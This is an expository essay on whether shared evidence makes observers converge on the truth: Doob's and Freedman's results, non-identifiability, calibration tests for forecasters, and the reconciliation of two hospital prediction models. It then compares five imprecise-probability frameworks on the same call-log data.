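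Real people would probably notice when the evidence didn't fit their assumptions. Acemoglu and colleagues imagine a university president who hears that a certain journal publishes only exceptional work. Three papers there make a strong case for promoting a candidate, and five make a stronger one. With 2,000, the president would start to doubt the description of the journal. This is sensible, but Bayes' rule provides no new hypotheses. The president must either have thought from the start that the journal might be worthless or set the rule aside and think again.

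### Infinitely many unknowns

When each trial has infinitely many possible outcomes, leaving room for the truth is no longer enough to guarantee that an observer will reach it. Suppose the engineers record how many times a caller redials before getting through, which could be any whole number, and each number has its own unknown probability. A starting belief leaves room for a hypothesis about these probabilities if it gives credence to every neighbourhood of that hypothesis. Freedman proved that for any two such hypotheses, there is a starting belief that leaves room for the first, yet leads an observer to the second when the first is true.

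Rare outcomes cause the failure because an observer can give credence to many hypotheses that are almost exactly right about redial counts up to a thousand but badly wrong about larger ones. Once callers occasionally redial more than a thousand times, those hypotheses fail, and one that was worse overall can survive. Freedman and Persi Diaconis showed in 1986 that fairly natural starting beliefs can also fail. In their example, a scientist repeatedly measures one quantity without knowing how the errors are distributed, and for some distributions the estimate never approaches the true value.

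Belot notes that good starting beliefs exist for Freedman's problem, and that statisticians know conditions that guarantee success in many others. The redial counts also allow a simple check, because the observed share of each number converges on its true probability, and anyone who compared their credences with those shares would see the gap. But applying the formula gives them no reason to check, because by Doob's theorem every observer is certain in advance of reaching the truth.

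### What the flags leave open

A detector scans items in a factory and flags 60% of them as faulty. Let r be the share that really are faulty and a the detector's accuracy, the probability that it is right about any item, faulty or not. The share it flags is

ra + (1 − r)(1 − a)

An observer who is sure that the detector is 90% accurate infers that 62.5% of the items are faulty, since 0.625 × 0.9 + 0.375 × 0.1 is 0.6. Another observer, sure that it is 70% accurate, infers 75%, since 0.75 × 0.7 + 0.25 × 0.3 is also 0.6. The ranges in the table are approximate 95% ranges.

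| Items scanned | Estimate if sure of 90% accuracy | Estimate if sure of 70% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 62.5% (50% to 75%) | 75% (51% to 99%) |
| 10,000 | 62.5% (61.3% to 63.7%) | 75% (72.6% to 77.4%) |

After 100 items the observers' ranges overlap, and each observer could accept that the other might be right. After 10,000 items the ranges are far apart. The extra flags have made both observers more confident and their disagreement sharper, and no number of flags will bring them to agree.

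Statisticians call this problem *non-identifiability*. Different combinations of fault rate and accuracy give the same probability for every possible record of flags, so we cannot tell from the flags which combination is correct. Belot gives a simpler case, in which someone hears the results of a coin's tosses and must work out whether it is a nickel, a dime or a quarter.

The merging theorems still hold here, because both observers expect 60% of the next thousand items to set off the detector. But they disagree about the underlying faults, which are what the factory's owner cares about in practice.

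Other evidence could help. If somebody took 50 items apart and found that the detector had been right about 45 of them, the odds of 90% accuracy over 70% would rise by a factor of about 340. But this would not move an observer who was *sure* of 70%, since that observer gives 90% zero credence. The two observers need a different kind of evidence, and they also need to have started out less certain.

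### Small doubts and lasting disagreement

Acemoglu and colleagues prove that nearly complete agreement about how to read the evidence need not lead to nearly complete agreement about the answer. Their example, which an inspection can illustrate, has two possible states of the world and two possible signals.

Two inspectors want to know whether a site is contaminated. One starts with a credence of 1/3 that it is, and the other with 2/3. They test point after point with the same instrument. The first inspector is 99% sure that the instrument reacts at about 70% of points on a contaminated site and about 30% on a clean one. The second is 99% sure that the figures are about 71% and 29%. In both cases, "about" means within a quarter of a percentage point. Both inspectors assign the remaining 1% to the possibility that the instrument is useless and reacts at some arbitrary rate.

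Suppose the instrument reacts at 70% of points. After 1,000 tests, that rate is close enough to both predictions that both inspectors are almost certain the site is contaminated. After a million tests, the second inspector can tell that the rate is 70% and not 71%. That rate is very improbable if the instrument works as the second inspector believes, so they conclude that the instrument is useless and return to a credence of 2/3. The first inspector remains almost certain that the site is contaminated.

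Whatever the long-run rate is, the inspectors end up about a third apart or more. Both can foresee this, and each expects to learn the truth while the other fails to. This also happens if their figures are closer together and their doubts are smaller, as long as the bands around the two figures do not overlap.

The pattern of convergence followed by separation is general. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that when the doubts are small enough, the two people's credences stay very close for long periods in the middle, however far apart they are at the beginning and the end. Two people who have agreed through years of shared data could therefore still come to disagree.

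How worrying this is depends on how people's doubts are distributed. The lasting disagreement shrinks to nothing as the doubts shrink if credence in unexpected rates falls off as steeply as the edges of a bell curve, but not if it falls off more slowly, as in the Pareto distribution that economists use for large fortunes. Few people could say which shape their doubts have. Acemoglu and colleagues think the result explains why economists often read the same estimate differently, with those who expect a small effect quicker to suspect the method.

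### Is it arrogant to expect success?

Belot objects to the certainty that Doob's theorem gives every observer. "Orgulity" is an old word for pride.

In one of Belot's examples, an observer watches Hyperion, a moon of Saturn that may tumble chaotically, and writes 1 or 0 each second according to which of two points on its surface is nearer the planet. No finite record can settle whether the full sequence is periodic, because any run of digits could continue periodically or not. Belot calls an observer *open-minded* if, whatever the digits so far, some further digits would raise their credence that the sequence is periodic to at least one half and others would lower it below one half.

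A sequence can keep such an observer changing their mind forever if it repeats itself until they think it is probably periodic, breaks the pattern until they change their mind, then repeats everything so far until they change it back, and so on. Belot also argues that most sequences are like this, in a topological sense of "most". If two players take turns adding blocks of digits to a sequence, a player who wants the observer to change their mind endlessly can always succeed, whatever the other player adds. Yet the observer must give zero credence to ever meeting such a sequence.

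The sense of "most" is the weak point. *Standards for Modest Bayesian Credences*, by Cisewski, Kadane and colleagues, shows that by the same standard almost no sequence of coin tosses has a share of heads that settles down. However a sequence begins, adding enough heads will push the share close to 1, and adding enough tails after that will push it close to 0. Someone who took the standard as a guide to credence would have to be certain, whatever the tosses showed, that the share will swing forever between values near 0 and near 1, which is hardly modest. The reply seems right about topology, but it does not entirely remove Belot's discomfort, because an observer can know exactly how to build a sequence that would defeat them and still be unable to give it any credence.

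Zaffora Blando proves in *Pride and Probability* that for several classes of question, roughly those that finite evidence can come close to answering, an observer reaches the truth on most sequences in both the probabilistic and the topological sense. But every sufficiently complex class includes questions for which the observer does so in one sense and not the other.

Elga (2015), in *Bayesian humility*, accepts that people may doubt their own convergence and blames the axiom of *countable additivity*. This axiom requires that the probability that one of an endless list of mutually exclusive possibilities is true equals the sum of their separate probabilities. De Finetti rejected the axiom and required this equality only for finite lists.

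Suppose you have a credence of 1/2 that a lamp will never come on and 1/2 that it will come on some day. With countable additivity, your credences in the particular days must add up to 1/2, so the days still to come eventually have almost none left. If the lamp stays dark, you become nearly certain that it always will. Without countable additivity, you can give zero credence to each particular day and still give 1/2 to "some day". Then a billion dark days leave you at 1/2, and you can admit from the start that you may never learn the answer.

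*Deceptive Credences* (2020) argues that proposals like Elga's support credences that are deceptive, not modest. Suppose the lamp is connected to one of two machines, and you think each equally likely. The first turns the lamp on after a number of days set by tossing a coin until it lands heads. The second will also turn it on some day, but you give each particular day zero credence. Whichever day the lamp comes on, that day had positive probability only under the first machine, so you will become certain that the lamp is connected to the first. You know this in advance, yet you still think the second machine is equally likely.

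Mathematicians are still working out how observers learn without countable additivity. In 2021 the philosopher Michael Nielsen published a theorem giving two conditions as necessary and sufficient for such an observer to converge in a strong sense. Strong convergence means that you can set aside a small share of the possible sequences in advance, and for any accuracy you choose, there is a deadline by which all the rest reach it. In September 2026, *Almost-Uniform Bayesian Convergence to the Truth Is Not Characterized by Countable Additivity* (Khan, Pedersen and Stinchcombe) refuted the theorem by constructing credences that meet both conditions and reach the truth with probability 1, but with no such deadline. The paper also proved that uncountably many sets of credences break the axiom and still converge in the strong sense. An observer who gives up countable additivity can therefore be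 humble but doesn't have to be. The paper takes no side between Belot and Elga.

### Can a track record show that a forecaster knows the chances?

An outsider who can't inspect a forecaster's starting beliefs can still check the forecasts against what happens. The usual check is calibration, but a forecaster can pass it while knowing very little. In a town where it rains every second day, someone who always announces a 50% chance of rain is perfectly calibrated, even though the pattern makes it possible to predict exactly which days will be rainy.

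The statistician Philip Dawid proved in 1982 that forecasters whose credences obey the laws of probability, including countable additivity, must be certain of their own long-run calibration. They can still be miscalibrated. Belot describes a worst case in which it rains whenever the forecast is below 50% and stays dry otherwise, so no fixed forecasting method is calibrated.

In 1985 Dawid considered a much harder test, which the 50% forecaster in the rainy town would fail. It requires calibration on every set of days that a computer program could pick out in advance, such as even-numbered days or days after two dry ones. Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein explain Dawid's result in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (2022). If two forecasters' methods can run on a computer and both pass the test, their forecasts must approximately agree on all but a finite number of days.

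If one forecaster says 70% and the other says 50% on infinitely many days, a program can calculate both forecasts and pick out exactly those days. The share of those days with rain cannot approach both 70% and 50%, so at least one forecaster fails the test.

This is a strong form of agreement that does not require similar starting beliefs. But it holds only in the limit, and the two forecasters may differ widely on any finite record. It also does not show that they have found the true probabilities. Roth and colleagues imagine that before time began, God randomly picked the days on which it would rain. The true probability of rain is then 1 on those days and 0 on the others. No program could calculate God's list, and the only forecast that passes Dawid's test in the long run is 50% every day. Two forecasters who pass would therefore agree with each other in the long run, but their forecasts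 would be 50 percentage points from the true probability every day.

A forecaster can also pass tests without knowing anything about the weather. In 1998, Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra published a method that achieves calibration even if an opponent who knows the method chooses the weather. It picks forecasts partly at random, so the opponent cannot know whether today's forecast will be just above or just below 50%.

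In 2003 Alvaro Sandroni extended this to any test that is sure to pass someone who knows the true probabilities, showing that a forecaster who knows nothing about them can pass it too. The argument treats the test as a game between the forecaster and the weather. Whatever random process produces the weather, a forecaster who announced that process's probabilities would pass. Von Neumann's theorem about two-player games then implies that a single randomised strategy passes against any weather. So a good record on such a test does not show that a forecaster knows the chances.

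When there are two forecasters, however, a test can distinguish one who knows the true probabilities from one who does not. Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein, and separately Yossi Feinberg and Colin Stewart, designed such tests in 2008. Feinberg and Stewart's test compares the forecasters on the days when they disagree, since they cannot both be right.

### Two models that correct each other

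Roth and colleagues turn this comparison into a procedure for repairing forecasts. Suppose a hospital has two models that predict whether a patient will return within a month, and data on 10,000 patients that neither model has used.

1. Find the patients for whom the models differ by more than some margin, say ten percentage points.
2. Separate those to whom model A gives the higher probability from those to whom model B does.
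3. In each group, compare both models' average prediction with the share of patients who returned.
4. Take the model and group with the most serious error, allowing for the size of the group, and shift all of that model's predictions for the group by the amount of the error.
5. Repeat until the models differ by more than the margin for only a few patients.

Suppose model A gives 1,000 patients higher probabilities of returning than model B does, averaging 40% against B's 20%, and 210 of them return. Model A's predictions for this group are 19 points too high on average, far more than chance would explain, so the hospital subtracts 19 points from each of them. This also lowers the model's *Brier score*, the average squared difference between prediction and outcome, by the group's share of all patients times the square of the shift. The group is a tenth of the patients, so the score falls by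 0.1 × 0.19², or about 0.0036.

The process must end, because a Brier score cannot fall below zero and each correction lowers one by at least a fixed amount. If α is the share of patients on whom the hospital will tolerate disagreement and ε is the margin, the number of corrections is at most

(B₁ + B₂) × 16 / (αε²)

where B₁ and B₂ are the models' initial scores. With scores of 0.2 each, a margin of ten points and a tolerance of 5%, the limit is 12,800 corrections. This is a worst case. The amount of data needed does not depend on how complicated the models are. Leaving aside constants and slowly growing factors, making the models agree on all but 5% of patients takes about 400 times as much data as estimating the average for one group of that size.

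The result rules out a case in which two equally good models disagree about many people and neither can be improved. Data scientists do encounter such pairs, but Roth and colleagues attribute this to choosing models from a restricted family, such as decision trees of limited depth. The corrected models may fall outside that family.

The procedure works only if both sides accept the same outcomes. In the factory, nobody has recorded which items were faulty, so the two observers have nothing to check their predictions against and the procedure cannot start. Roth and colleagues also say that it guarantees agreement, not truth. Each correction brings a model closer to the true probabilities, but the process stops when the two models agree, and they may still be far from those probabilities. Roth and colleagues think that agreement reached this way makes the forecasts objective to that extent.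 This is objectivity in the *agreed* sense, with the important addition that the evidence has proved the abandoned forecasts wrong.

### One person, one outcome

Each patient will either return within the month or not, and nobody can rerun the month to see how often they would return. In a 2017 paper on individual risk, Dawid distinguished two ways to understand a probability for a single case. The first starts with groups and uses the rate in a group the patient belongs to, so it requires the same choice between groups as Kyburg's theory and the coin study. If you use everything you know about the patient, the group may contain only that patient. The second starts with individuals. A model gives each person a probability, and you check the model by averaging its predictions over groups, which never tests the individual probabilities on their own.

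Reconciling two models makes the choice of group matter less, since any two reconciled models must also give similar averages for every large group. But they can still disagree about some individuals. Roth and colleagues discuss a man called Kasey, who is among the 1% of people on whom two reconciled models disagree. They admit that they can say nothing about his true probability. They can promise that few people are in his position, so an institution could feasibly refer such cases to a panel of experts or use whichever prediction favours the person. That is a reasonable policy, but it doesn't settle Kasey's probability.

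Kim (2024), in *Can Machines Learn the True Probabilities?*, asks when a machine could learn true probabilities, if there are any. To learn them, the machine must assign the true probability all but a finite number of times in an endless series of opportunities, and it must be assured that it is right. Kim distinguishes *self-assured* calibration, which has probability 1 according to the forecaster, from *truly guaranteed* calibration, which has probability 1 according to the true probabilities. Dawid's 1982 theorem gives a forecaster the first kind, but learning requires the second.

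Kim's main theorem is that, under some basic assumptions, machines can learn true probabilities if and only if they can observe them directly. Roughly, a machine observes a probability directly when it can calculate it as a frequency in a true population it has been given. It can't do this for the probability that a particular patient will return, because the population contains one person and one outcome.

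The strictness of the definition explains part of this result. An estimate of 0.6999 for a true rate of 0.7 does not count as learning, although it is close enough for most engineering purposes. The estimates in Doob's theorem get arbitrarily close to the true rate but may never equal it. Kim's other conclusion matters more in practice. The observations don't have to be independent of one another, but they must come from a process whose probabilities stay the same. A call log that spans several software updates may not meet that condition.

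## Five formal frameworks applied to the same data

The theorems about shared evidence describe an endless log. People with finite logs have to write down one or more numbers that reflect both the log's contents and its length. Risk analysts, statisticians and computer scientists have developed formal frameworks for this, which differ in how they relate belief to frequency.

Suppose the video engineers have one of three logs, in which 7 of 10, 70 of 100, or 700 of 1,000 calls connected. As before, k of the n calls connected, and θ is the unknown long-run share of calls that connect. Assume the calls are independent and θ does not change.

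### A credence about a frequency

In 1981 the American risk analysts Stanley Kaplan and John Garrick proposed a format called "probability of frequency". They defined a frequency as the result of repeating a situation many times, even if only in imagination, and a probability as a degree of confidence. An analyst who does not know how often a pump fails therefore draws a curve showing how much confidence to place in each possible failure frequency. The format represents both subjective and objective uncertainty without turning one into the other, because more data narrow the curve but do not change the frequency.

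A log of calls changes the curve the same way it changed the pessimist's and the optimist's beliefs, so a flat starting curve becomes Beta(k + 1, n − k + 1) after k of n calls connect. This gives 95% credence to the range 0.390 to 0.891 after 10 calls, 0.604 to 0.781 after 100, and 0.671 to 0.728 after 1,000. The credence that the next call connects is the curve's mean, (k + 1)/(n + 2), which is 0.667, 0.696 and 0.700 for the three logs.

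Ignorance is harder to represent, and *The Imprecise Dirichlet Model* (Bernard, 2006) lists several curves that statisticians have proposed for someone who knows nothing. After 7 successes in 10 calls, the flat curve, which seems the natural choice, gives the next call a 0.667 probability of connecting. Harold Jeffreys's curve gives 0.682, and J. B. S. Haldane's gives 0.700. After 1,000 calls at the same success rate, the three answers differ by less than 0.0005. Haldane's curve puts so much weight on the extremes that after one successful call, an observer using it would be certain that every call connects.

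The flat curve also depends on how people sort the possibilities. In an example that Bernard takes from the statistician Peter Walley, someone draws six marbles from a bag: blue, green, blue, blue, green and red. If the categories are "red" and "other", starting with a flat curve gives a probability of 2/8 that the next marble is red. If the categories are red, blue and green, the probability is 2/9, even though the evidence about red marbles is the same.

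Other critics object to the frequency. The Norwegian risk researcher Terje Aven argues that a one-off event, such as the failure of a unique structure, is repeated only in the analyst's mind, so the curve has no definite quantity to describe. The engineers can ignore this objection because they can always make more calls. An analyst of unique events could treat the curve as a summary of predictions, as de Finetti did, but the curve would then no longer separate belief from a fact about the world.

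### Bounds from many starting beliefs

Walley's *imprecise Dirichlet model* of 1996 avoids choosing a starting curve. It uses every curve of the form Beta(st, s(1 − t)), where t can be any number between 0 and 1 and s is fixed. Someone who holds one of these curves expects a share t of calls to connect, and s measures how strongly they expect it. Bayes' rule updates all of the curves on the log, and the model reports the lowest and highest probabilities that they give the next call:

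lower = k/(n + s)  upper = (k + s)/(n + s)

The effect is the same as adding s imaginary calls to the log, which all fail for the lower bound and all connect for the upper bound. With s = 2, the bounds are 0.583 and 0.750 after 10 calls, 0.686 and 0.706 after 100, and 0.699 and 0.701 after 1,000.

With no data the bounds are 0 and 1, which is how the model represents ignorance. For the marbles, the bounds on the probability of red are 0.125 and 0.375 however people group the other colours, and Lee reproduces both figures in a software example. The bounds also answer Popper's puzzle about the penny, because they narrow even when the evidence is evenly split, from 0 and 1 before any data to 0.495 and 0.505 after 100 successes and 100 failures.

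Coolen and Augustin repeat an interpretation by the statisticians Teddy Seidenfeld and Larry Wasserman in *Learning from multinomial data*, in which the bounds describe a contaminated frequency. A share n/(n + s) of the belief follows the observed frequency, and the remaining s/(n + s) could be distributed among the outcomes in any way. On this interpretation, the bounds approach the observed frequency simply because the second share shrinks as n grows.

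The choice of s remains open. As s approaches 0, the model becomes Haldane's, which Bernard criticises for learning too quickly, and as s increases without limit, the bounds stay at 0 and 1 whatever the data. With s = 1, the bounds after 10 calls would be 0.636 and 0.727.

Piatti, Zaffalon and Trojani (2005), in *Limits of Learning from Imperfect Observations under Prior Ignorance*, found a more serious problem. If the logging software has some chance of recording a successful call as a failure and some chance of the reverse, perhaps one in a million each, Walley's bounds on the probability that the next call succeeds stay at 0 and 1 after any number of calls.

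This happens because some of the starting beliefs are extreme. Someone who is almost certain that every call connects will explain a recorded failure as a logging error. However long the log is, the model includes one belief extreme enough to explain away every failure in it and another extreme enough to explain away every success. In one example, 12 of 35 observations are of the first of two types, and the observer misreads a fifth of the cases. The highest probability for the first type appears to be about 0.34 unless one includes starting beliefs within a hundred-thousandth of certainty, where it climbs to 1.

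Piatti and colleagues think this raises a serious question about using the model in practice, since real observations are never perfect. One could exclude the extreme beliefs by keeping t between, say, 0.01 and 0.99. The bounds would then converge again, but they would start at 0.01 and 0.99 instead of 0 and 1, so the user would no longer be claiming total ignorance. The result suggests that an observer who rules out nothing in advance and allows for error in every reading can't learn.

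### Opinions with a separate entry for uncertainty

The Norwegian computer scientist Audun Jøsang introduced *subjective logic* in 1997. It is one of the measures that OMG's standard accepts for an uncertainty. An *opinion* about a statement has four parts. Belief b is the support for the statement, disbelief d is the support against it, and uncertainty u is the part that the evidence leaves uncommitted. These three add up to 1. The base rate a is the probability that the agent would give the statement without any evidence. The probability that the agent should use for a bet is

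P = b + a·u

With no evidence, b and d are 0, u is 1, and P equals the base rate.

Jøsang links opinions to Beta curves, and Dezert, Tchamova and colleagues, in *Can we trust subjective logic for information fusion?*, set out the version he adopted in about 2003. An opinion corresponds to the curve Beta(α, β), with

α = 2a + 2b/u  β = 2(1 − a) + 2d/u

Because b + d = 1 − u, the sum α + β is 2/u. The curve starts with a total strength of 2 and gains 1 with each call, so the sum must also be n + 2. It follows that

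b = k/(n + 2)  d = (n − k)/(n + 2)  u = 2/(n + 2)

After 100 calls, the engineers' opinion has a belief b of 0.686, a disbelief of 0.294 and an uncertainty u of 0.020. Support for the statement is at least b, and at most b + u if all the uncertainty resolves in its favour. These bounds equal k/(n + 2) and (k + 2)/(n + 2), which are Walley's bounds with s = 2. If the base rate is 1/2, the opinion's Beta distribution is the one Kaplan and Garrick's analyst would get from a uniform prior. The three frameworks are therefore consistent on these data but describe different features of the result.

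Jøsang's version adds a distinction between *aleatory* and *epistemic* opinions. An aleatory opinion is about a repeatable process, such as whether calls on this system connect. Its uncertainty can have any size and falls as the log grows. An epistemic opinion is about one particular event whose outcome is already settled, such as who shot President Kennedy or whether the 37th call connected. Jøsang requires the uncertainty of an epistemic opinion to be as large as possible without changing P, because a single event either happened or did not, so it makes little sense to hold both firm belief and firm disbelief about it.

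Suppose somebody has lost the entry for the 37th call and knows only the totals for 100 calls. With a base rate of 1/2, P is 0.696. The largest possible uncertainty is 2(1 − P), or 0.608, which leaves a belief of 0.392 and a disbelief of 0. The same log gives an uncertainty of 0.02 about calls in general and 0.61 about the 37th call. If the log kept growing, the uncertainty about calls in general would approach 0, but the uncertainty about the 37th call would approach 0.6. To reduce it further, the engineers would need evidence about that call itself.

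Jøsang's labels may confuse readers of OMG's standard, which calls an uncertainty aleatory only if nothing can reduce it. Jøsang uses the word for a kind of question, and the u in an aleatory opinion is the part that more evidence reduces.

Dezert and colleagues make two relevant criticisms of this framework. They argue that an opinion without its base rate is just an interval, since b and b + u determine the rest. This is true, but it doesn't make the framework wrong. They also object that Jøsang has used inconsistent links to the Beta curve. Under the 1997 version, the uncertainty after n calls is 1/(n + 1), so it would be 0.091 after 10 calls instead of 0.167. He later replaced the 2 with an adjustable weight, W, which has the same role as Walley's s. This removes the inconsistency, but the user must now choose how fast uncertainty falls. That choice matters because some designers of neural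 networks use this link to make a network output its own uncertainty.

### Belief functions

The American statistician Arthur Dempster developed the ideas behind *belief functions* in the 1960s. Glenn Shafer turned them into a general theory of evidence in 1976, and the Belgian researcher Philippe Smets later defended a version that doesn't depend on underlying probabilities. A probability distribution divides one unit of belief among single possibilities. A belief function can also give some of that unit, the *mass* m, to a set of possibilities without dividing it further. The belief in A and its plausibility are

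Bel(A) = Σ m(B) for all B inside A  Pl(A) = Σ m(B) for all B that overlap A

*Belief Functions and the Transferable Belief Model* (Smets, 2000) gives the example of a witness who says that a killer was male. You think the witness is 70% reliable, and before the testimony you thought either sex equally likely. A Bayesian calculation gives a probability of 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85 that the killer is male. Smets's model gives a belief of 0.7 that the killer is male and 0 that the killer is female. The other 0.3 stays on "male or female", because the testimony tells you nothing if the witness is unreliable. Smets regards the extra 0.15 in the Bayesian answer as justified only if some random process had picked the killer from a population that was half male.

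A belief function represents total ignorance by putting all the mass on the whole set of possibilities. Smets argues for this with an example. Three sheets of paper, A, B and C, each carry a statement. Exactly one statement is true, and you haven't read any of them. By symmetry, you should believe equally in A, B and C. You also have no reason to believe more in "A or B" than in C. No probability distribution can meet both conditions, because "A or B" would have to be twice as probable as C. A belief function can meet both by assigning 0 to A, B, C and "A or B". People still have to bet, so Smets adds a separate step that turns the belief function into probabilities by dividing the mass on each set equally among its members.

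For the call log, Dempster imagined that each call has a hidden number, drawn evenly from between 0 and 1, and that the call connects if its number is no greater than θ. If 7 of 10 calls connected, θ must lie between the seventh and eighth smallest hidden numbers. The ten numbers cut the line from 0 to 1 into eleven gaps, and the next call's number is equally likely to fall in any of them. In seven gaps the call is sure to connect, in three it is sure to fail, and in the gap that contains θ it could do either. The masses are therefore

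m(connects) = k/(n + 1)  m(fails) = (n − k)/(n + 1)  m(either) = 1/(n + 1)

These are Walley's bounds with s = 1.

Denœux (2013), in the tutorial *Belief functions*, asks how anyone can justify choosing one hidden variable over another when nobody observes either. Cuzzolin (2026), in *Statistical inference with belief functions*, makes the same criticism. For yes/no data there are two fairly good replies. Smets derived the same masses without a hidden variable, mainly from the principle that belief in an event should equal its long-run frequency when that frequency is known. Shafer suggested in 1982 that someone could be certain that the calls have a long-run frequency but have no belief about its value. Cuzzolin reports that for yes/no data exactly one belief function fits this description and that it agrees with Dempster's, though Shafer did not publish the proofs.

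Shafer's 1976 book has another method, which rates each possible frequency by how well it explains the log compared with the best explanation:

pl(θ) = θ^k (1 − θ)^(n−k) / [(k/n)^k (1 − k/n)^(n−k)]

A connection rate of 0.5 has a plausibility of 0.44 after 7 successes in 10 calls and 0.0003 after 70 in 100. Cuzzolin objects that the method can assign belief only to nested sets, a small part of what the theory can express, and that the answer can depend on whether the evidence is combined as likelihoods or as beliefs.

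### Requiring belief to approach the frequency

Denœux (2006), in *Constructing Belief Functions from Sample Data Using Multinomial Confidence Regions*, set two requirements for an agent's belief function, Bel. For every event A, Bel(A) must approach the true frequency of A as the sample grows. Bel(A) must also not exceed the true frequency of any A in at least 95% of samples, or another share the user chooses. He could not require this of every sample, because an event seen in a finite sample may still have a true frequency of one in a billion. An agent who could never overstate a frequency would have to set Bel(A) to zero for every event that was not certain in advance.

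Denœux met both requirements by using the ends of a confidence interval. Let c be 3.84, the standard constant for 95% confidence. Then

m(connects) = (c + 2k − √Δ) / (2(n + c)), where Δ = c(c + 4k(n − k)/n)

The mass on failure has the same form with n − k in place of k, and the remaining mass is on "either". After 10 calls the masses are 0.397 for connecting, 0.108 for failing and 0.495 for either. After 100 they are 0.604, 0.219 and 0.177, and after 1,000 they are 0.671, 0.272 and 0.057.

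He compared this method with Dempster's by simulating 100 samples of 30 draws from an urn in which 30% of the balls were white. About 95% of his belief functions stayed within the true frequencies, which meets the second requirement, while most of Dempster's did not. Dempster's method is still sound for beliefs about the *frequency* itself, as opposed to predictions. These beliefs come from the interval between the two hidden numbers, and for yes/no data the ends of this interval lead to the classical exact confidence interval, which runs from 0.600 to 0.788 after 100 calls. *A New Method for Multinomial Inference using Dempster-Shafer Theory* (2024) likewise says that Dempster's yes/no method has good long-run properties.

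Denœux's first requirement, that a method's belief must approach the frequency as evidence accumulates, is the clearest formal statement of what *matched* means. But the guarantee depends on random draws from an unchanging urn. It also applies to the method over many samples, so the engineers cannot use it to determine whether their own log is among the 5% that mislead.

### Combining two logs

Suppose that one engineer has the log of 10 calls and another has a separate log of 100 calls. In Jøsang's framework, the combined uncertainty is

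u = u₁u₂ / (u₁ + u₂ − u₁u₂)

which comes to 0.018, or 2/112. The combined belief is 77/112, or 0.688. This is exactly the opinion that someone would form from a single log with 77 successes in 110 calls.

Dezert and colleagues call the rule illogical because the product b₁b₂, which represents the two sources agreeing, adds nothing to the combined belief. They compare it with *Dempster's rule*, which multiplies the masses of two sources, assigns each product to the outcomes its two sets share, discards the contradictory products and rescales the rest. For the same two opinions, Dempster's rule gives a belief of 644/804, or 0.801, that the next call connects, which is higher than the upper bound from either log, although 70% of the calls connected in each.

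The complaint seems right for witnesses but wrong for logs. If two independent witnesses each give some support to the claim that the killer was male, their agreement should strengthen the support for that claim. Two logs that both show a rate of 70% give better evidence that the rate is 70% than one log would, but they give no evidence that it is 80%.

In a related objection, the computer scientist Pei Wang argued in 1994 that belief functions cannot both include ordinary chances as a special case and use Dempster's rule to combine separate bodies of evidence. If people apply the rule to predictions from one log after another, belief approaches 1 instead of 0.7. Dempster had already avoided this problem by applying the rule to beliefs about θ and making the prediction only at the end, which gives 77/111, or 0.694, for two logs. The engineers therefore have to know whether their evidence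 is about one event or about a rate before they can combine it.

### Liu's switch from belief degrees to probability

The Chinese mathematician Baoding Liu founded *uncertainty theory* in 2007 for cases where people have few or no data and must rely on experts. An expert's *belief degree* in an event is a number from 0 to 1, but it does not follow the laws of probability. Liu's measure M obeys four axioms:

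1. M is 1 for the event that includes every possibility.
2. M(A) + M(not A) = 1.
3. M(A or B or …) is at most M(A) + M(B) + ….
4. For independent events, M(A and B) is the smaller of M(A) and M(B).

The last axiom is the biggest difference from probability theory, which multiplies instead. Liu represents ignorance with a single number, choosing the value closest to 0.5 when several would be reasonable, so an event that nobody knows anything about gets 0.5.

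Liu recommends probability theory when there are enough data for the estimated distribution to be close to the long-run frequency, and uncertainty theory when there are not. This framework comes closer than the others to OMG's rule, because the evidence changes both the kind of number and the laws it follows.

Suppose that experts use the log to assign a belief degree of 0.7 to each of two independent calls connecting. Before the switch from belief degrees to probabilities, the degree for both calls connecting is 0.7. After it, the probability is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. For ten calls all connecting, the degree is 0.7 and the probability is 0.028. Nothing about the video system changes at the switch, and one more call in the log could trigger it. Liu's criterion is that the distribution be "close enough" to the frequency. Like OMG's "enough evidence", this leaves the threshold to the user.

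A curve over frequencies changes gradually as the log grows. If the curve starts flat, the credence that the next ten calls all connect is 0.055 after 10 logged calls, 0.032 after 100 and 0.029 after 1,000. The credence starts above 0.028 because an observer who is unsure of the rate has to allow for the possibility that it is high.

Liu defends the fourth axiom with the example of a 90-ton truck that has to cross 50 bridges. Each bridge can carry about 100 tons, but nobody has tested them, and the experts, who tend to give ranges that are too wide, spread their belief evenly from 80 to 120 tons. The belief degree that any one bridge will hold is then 0.75. Liu's rule also gives 0.75 for the whole crossing, while treating the belief degrees as independent probabilities gives 0.75⁵⁰, less than one in a million, even though the truck is practically certain to succeed.

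The story shows that multiplying the probabilities can be badly wrong, but a Bayesian need not assume the independence that multiplying requires. The probabilities are not independent if the experts' doubt is mostly about something the bridges share, such as the quality of the steel or the experts' own judgement. When the doubt is entirely shared, ordinary probability also gives 0.75. Liu's rule gives 0.75 even when the doubts are unrelated. Under that rule, a manager who relies on 50 unrelated suppliers, each with a belief degree of 0.75, would plan on a 0.75 degree of belief that all of them will deliver, which seems far too optimistic.

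### An uncertainty of 0.02 and an interval of 0.18

The table gives the results for all five frameworks, with Dempster's and Denœux's methods as two versions of belief functions. The rows for probability of frequency and for Denœux use 95% levels, and the Liu rows assume that the experts rely on the observed share.

| Framework and quantity | No calls | 10 calls | 100 calls | 1,000 calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
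| Probability of frequency, flat start: range for θ | 0.025 to 0.975 | 0.390 to 0.891 | 0.604 to 0.781 | 0.671 to 0.728 |
| Walley, s = 2: bounds for the next call | 0 to 1 | 0.583 to 0.750 | 0.686 to 0.706 | 0.699 to 0.701 |
| Jøsang: belief, disbelief, uncertainty | 0, 0, 1 | 0.583, 0.250, 0.167 | 0.686, 0.294, 0.020 | 0.699, 0.299, 0.002 |
| Dempster: belief and plausibility for the next call | 0 to 1 | 0.636 to 0.727 | 0.693 to 0.703 | 0.699 to 0.700 |
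| Denœux: belief and plausibility for the next call | 0 to 1 | 0.397 to 0.892 | 0.604 to 0.781 | 0.671 to 0.728 |
| Liu: one call connects | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Liu: two independent calls both connect | 0.5 | 0.7, or 0.49 after the switch | 0.7, or 0.49 after the switch | 0.7, or 0.49 after the switch |

The intervals shrink at two different speeds, just as the pessimist's and the optimist's estimates converged faster than their ranges narrowed. Walley's bounds and Jøsang's uncertainty have a width of 2/(n + 2), which shrinks as 1/n. The 95% ranges have a width of roughly

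2 × 1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3/n) ≈ 1.8/√n

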